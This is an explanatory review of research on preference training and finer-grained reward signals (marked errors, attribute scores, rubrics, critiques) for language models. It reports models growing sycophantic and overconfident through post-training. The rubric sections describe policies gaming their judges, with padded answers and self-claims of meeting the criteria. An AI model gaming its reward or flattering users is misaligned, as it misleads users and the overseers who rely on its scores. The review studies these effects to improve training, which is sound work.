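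*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed a similar reversal.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. Training with either PPO or DPO moved the ratings towards the top of the scale. When the researchers attached a high or low confidence score to the same answer, reward models scored the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that had lost their original comparison. Training the reward model to favour high confidence only on winning answers brought the policy's confidence closer to its accuracy.

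These results support the claim that preference training can make a model more confident, but they suggest a different explanation. Hosking and colleagues' argument implies that raters like assertive answers. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters slightly preferred plain statements to ones with added expressions of certainty, and they chose hedged answers least often. The reward model trained on these data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

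A bias against hedging can still produce models that sound confident, because people take plain statements as confident. In a trivia game, participants relied on nearly 90% of both plain and emphatic answers, but looked up about 90% of hedged ones. The analysis did not control for other differences in quality, so the raters may have had good reason to reject some hedged answers.

The results of Leng and colleagues are even less direct evidence of what raters prefer. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so raters had probably never judged any. The reward models' bias toward high confidence scores is more likely an extrapolation from other text.

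Human preferences aren't the only possible cause of confident wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95% per token. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. In one model that they followed through successive stages of training, supervised fine-tuning first narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference training then widened the lead of the top choice.

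The size of that increase depends on the test. For Qwen3-8B, the factor was 35 in the main experiment and 10 in another that used different prompts for the base model. The tests also measure the model's internal probabilities, and a model can be nearly certain of its next word while writing a sentence that expresses doubt. The clearest evidence that preference training contributes to the increase is that limiting how far DPO could separate preferred responses from rejected ones reduced confident errors by up to 35%.

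Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, showed that even a small part of the data can teach a model to be overconfident. They rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning examples to sound overconfident and, for 5% of the preference prompts, added overconfident responses as the preferred ones. The trained model then gave overconfident answers to other prompts. Because the researchers planted this pattern, the experiment doesn't show how strong it is in real human feedback.

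Other tendencies can also grow during preference training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested four openly documented series of models and found that post-training increased agreement with a user's stated view in all four. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the sharpest rise came during DPO, when the measured effect of stating a view went from 19 to 42 points. But DPO can use pairs labelled by a language model, so a rise at this stage doesn't by itself show that human raters caused it.

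Preference training doesn't always raise a model's stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues found no increase until they added a penalty for length. Preferences also differ, since Reddit's voters liked definite answers while PRISM's raters disliked definite opinions. Whether a new model becomes more assertive will depend on which of these judgments it learns from, how its reward model generalises from them, and how strongly the developer optimises for the reward model's scores.

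## Do more detailed forms of feedback track quality better?

Preference datasets favor different and sometimes opposite traits, partly because each judgment combines many qualities without a record of how the rater weighed them. Developers can ask raters for more detailed feedback instead. For example, someone rating instructions for removing bicycle pedals could mark any false sentences, score accuracy and clarity separately, or check the instructions against a list of requirements.

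| Form of feedback | What it records | How it becomes a reward | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | The type and place of each error | Reward models detect each type of error, and training adds up their scores | The developer |
| Attribute scores | A score for each of several qualities | A reward model predicts the scores, and a formula combines them | The developer |
| Features with a learned formula | A language model's score for each feature | A regression finds the combination that best predicts people's choices | The people choosing |
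| Rubric | Whether the answer meets each item | The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns | The rubric's author |
| Written critique | Faults described in words | A rater reads it before judging, or a model uses it to revise the answer | The rater, if there is one |

### Marking errors where they occur

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) directly compared marked errors with overall preferences. Their model answered factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Crowdworkers marked phrases that were irrelevant or repetitive, marked sentences that the passages did not support, and noted missing information. The same group also compared whole answers.

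The researchers trained one reward model for each of the three error types. The first gives +1 or −1 for each phrase, the second does the same for each sentence, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. Their weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A false sentence therefore subtracts 0.5 from the reward where it occurs, whereas an overall reward comes only at the end of the answer.

Crowdworkers then compared the two trained models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on marked errors on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained on preferences on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. That difference could easily be chance. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins to 19, and also made fewer factual errors.

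The same crowdworkers supplied the training feedback and judged the outputs, so the judges were not independent. This should have helped the preference-trained model in the overall comparison, because it had learned from the same kind of question. But its reward model predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, and a better one might have closed the gap.

The experiment also changed two things at once, since it separated the types of error and rewarded parts of an answer as the policy wrote them. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of timing alone in a second experiment, which trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text using the same automatic toxicity scorer either after every sentence or once at the end. Scoring every sentence reduced toxicity to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.130 for a single score, and kept the text more fluent. The same scorer supplied the reward and measured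 the result, so this shows that the policy learned the reward more efficiently, but not that people would find the text less toxic.

Crowdworkers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four. They agreed with one another more about errors than about overall preferences. But using error feedback also requires choosing error types that suit each task and running several reward models during training.

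### Separate scores for separate attributes

Attribute scores are simpler to collect, but they do not always improve a reward model. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had the same answers scored on five attributes and compared in pairs. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers:

| Training data | Accuracy |
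|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Preferences and how strong they were | 92.7% |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences with written reasons | 88.1% |

The benchmark's labels did not come from the raters who supplied the training data, although GPT-4 supplied some of the labels. One overall helpfulness score did as well as scores for five attributes, perhaps partly because correctness and helpfulness were so closely correlated in this dataset that the extra scores added little information. Combining the helpfulness score with preferences raised accuracy to 93.7%.

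The model trained on written reasons was also of a different kind, because it had to write an explanation before choosing. But when Wang and colleagues trained that kind of model to give only its choice, it scored 90.0%, so learning to explain made it less accurate. They had only about 6,600 training examples, and they caution that a larger or more structured set of reasons might give a different result.

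RewardBench may also be too easy to show a difference. In their later work on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues consider it no longer useful for comparing the best reward models, some of which score above 95%. They also note that the format of some answers gives away which is correct. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, the five attributes did slightly better than helpfulness alone (85.5% versus 84.2%).

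### Letting people's choices set the weights

Five attribute scores still have to become one reward, and the developer may have no good reason to give accuracy twice the weight of clarity instead of three times. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, avoid this decision by learning the weights from ordinary comparisons. A language model scores each answer on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and enough detail. The reward is then

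λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ₁₃r₁₃

where each r is a feature's score and each λ is its weight. A logistic regression chooses the weights that best predict which answer people preferred.

Go and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model. Claude 2 then compared each chosen answer with a random one from the same 16. Claude 2 had not scored the features, so its judgments were independent of the training signal, but no people judged the results.

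| Reward model | Wins on Bai and colleagues' conversations | Wins on questions from online forums |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same base model and preference data. The features clearly helped on the conversations, but the difference on forum questions is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. GPT-3.5 is a stronger model, so the first row doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

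The method also needs less data. With only 14 numbers to learn, including one for length, it gave stable results from about 500 comparisons. Go and colleagues also trained two copies on separate data and used one to select answers. The two copies' scores stayed closer together than those of two standard reward models, which suggests the chosen answers depended less on the quirks of a particular training set.

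But the method still relies on people's overall choices to set the weights, so a shared bias towards confident answers could increase the weight of any feature that correlates with confidence. One of the 13 features, "helpfulness", is close to an overall rating, and it had the largest weight when GPT-3.5 scored the features.

### How a rubric scores an answer

Rubrics replace general features with a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 items and gives each a weight. A judge model checks an answer against them, and the reward is the total weight of the items the answer meets divided by the weight of all items.

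One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units (mEq), but according to the reference answer, the patient should get only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Suppose answer A calculates the total clearly and tells the doctor to give all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation. Five items from the published rubric, with their original weights, score the answers as follows:

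| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 9 |

The dangerous answer, A, gets the higher reward, 0.53 against 0.47 for B. If the weight on the safe dose rises from 5 to 8, A still has 10 points but B has 12, out of a new total of 22. B then gets the higher reward, 0.55 against 0.45, although neither answer has changed and the judge has made the same five decisions.

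A doctor comparing the answers with an overall rating could reject A because of the dose alone. With a rubric, whoever writes it decides in advance how much the dose matters relative to the arithmetic, and in this dataset that was GPT-4o.

A rubric has an advantage when the rater lacks expertise. Someone who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug can still check whether an answer recommends the dose given in the rubric. The rubric's author has to establish the dose only once, so raters don't each have to know it or look it up.

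### Do rubrics improve the trained model?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge model's overall score from 1 to 10. They did not compare them with human preferences. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one set of experiments, they trained on some of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

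| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric, so part of a rubric's value may come from the correct information it contains. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics, so using them could reduce the cost considerably.

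GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also judged the HealthBench results, and HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so a model that had learned to satisfy this judge's checklists would have an advantage. Gunjal and colleagues also tested their models on difficult multiple-choice science questions, which have known answers. Training with rubrics still did better than training with an overall score, but by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

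The best results came from a version in which the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up the weights. In a separate test, removing the weight labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The weights can reverse the order of two answers, as in the bicarbonate example, but they made little difference on average in this test.

Rubrics can also supplement checks against a known result. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, one project trained on verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions, and the mixture did better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise mathematical reasoning that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

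### When a model learns the list

A rubric is a proxy too, so a policy can raise its score without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge can give credit for an item that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important.

To measure the first problem, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge. Three newer models from different companies then checked the items for which the model being trained had recently gained credit. With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of this new credit early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

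The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They gave credit when an answer met only one of an item's two requirements, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea as the right one. A stronger judge helps, but it costs more to run on every answer.

Spill-over between criteria doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges assess each medical item separately instead of the whole rubric at once, their agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

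The second problem remained even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead.

During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The three newer models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

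| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges played no part in training, but the comparison isn't neutral about length. They were told to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer could score lower than a shorter one with the same share of false claims. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the items rewarding content contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those items an answer met.

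People might also judge the answers differently, since many raters like longer ones. The three models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but only on whether answers met particular criteria. That agreement doesn't show people would prefer the original model overall.

On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults, but this can't explain the smaller fall because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. Testing whether better-balanced rubrics prevent the problem would require training with them.

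### Repairing the rubric

One possible repair is to penalize faults more heavily. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a judge model increase the weight of items that guard against errors and padding, so that an answer that violates one loses at least as many points as it could gain by adding content. The full bicarbonate rubric includes an item against giving the whole dose without mentioning the risk, but its weight is only 1. Answer A earns 10 points from the formula, the steps and the interpretation. If the item is meant to guard against an answer like A, the rule would raise its weight to about 10.

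Rubrics can also stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that at one point in training, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases. Some answers also included claims that they were correct or met the criteria, and the judge could reward them for it. To address this, the researchers had a judge quote the text that met each content item and told it not to give credit for such claims alone.

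Bias substitution can affect rubric rewards as well as ordinary reward models, so fixing one rubric item may push a policy towards a fault that another item misses. Developers therefore need to look for new faults as training proceeds.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that requires fewer resources than repeated checks by several strong models. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the strong models' scores rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped narrowing at about the point where further training with the weak judge no longer helped. The gap can show when to stop training, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

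### Critiques that help a rater

A written critique can add detail while leaving the final decision to the rater. For example, before someone rates the pedal instructions, a model could point out that the left pedal may have a reversed thread, which gives the rater a specific claim to check. But a critique could also make a good answer look worse by describing a nonexistent fault, or give the rater false confidence by missing a real one.

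Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests that weaker judges benefit most from this kind of help. They paired answers approved by medical practitioners with altered versions and asked models of different sizes to score them. A rubric helped every model identify the approved answer, and the smaller models improved most. People may respond differently, and the experiment tested rubrics, which list what to look for, rather than critiques, which point out what is wrong.

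Critiques can also improve an answer directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that a low correctness score is not enough, because it doesn't show where the mistake is in a long answer. They asked people to write 2 to 10 sentences about each answer and others to revise answers using those comments. They then trained one model to write critiques and another to revise answers.

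Adding these models to a chatbot already trained with an overall-preference reward model raised its score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 85.0 to 92.7. The gain required many drafts, critiques and revisions for each question, and a language model judged the results. This shows that critiques can improve a chatbot's score after preference training, but not that they would have been a better training signal or that they help people rate more accurately.

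### The case for one overall judgment

An overall judgment is simple to collect and doesn't require a new list of criteria for each task. It can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down. For example, a reader may notice that a reply to a grieving person sounds cold, but a rubric score won't reflect this unless the rubric's author thought to include warmth.

More detail also adds little when raters already judge well. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the overall comparison but used specialist raters and encouraged them to check facts online. Reward models trained on these choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results. The prompts, answers and base model may also have contributed to the gain, but it shows that reward models could still improve substantially without more detailed feedback.

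The argument for overall judgments is weaker when raters can't recognise a correct answer, because they then reward whatever they notice instead. A rubric based on verified facts can help these raters. The argument is also weaker when a developer needs to know why an overall score rose, because the developer can't tell from that score whether answers became more accurate or just more agreeable. Separate scores may show the difference.

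Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps a reward model trained on preferences and adds penalties during training. A language model compares high- and low-scoring answers to the same prompts to find serious flaws that only the high-scoring ones share. Each flaw it finds goes on a list of faults that lower the reward. The preference model can still reward qualities that nobody listed, and the list only has to cover faults that have appeared. But if the language model is biased toward the same padding or confident tone as the reward model, it may not identify them as faults.
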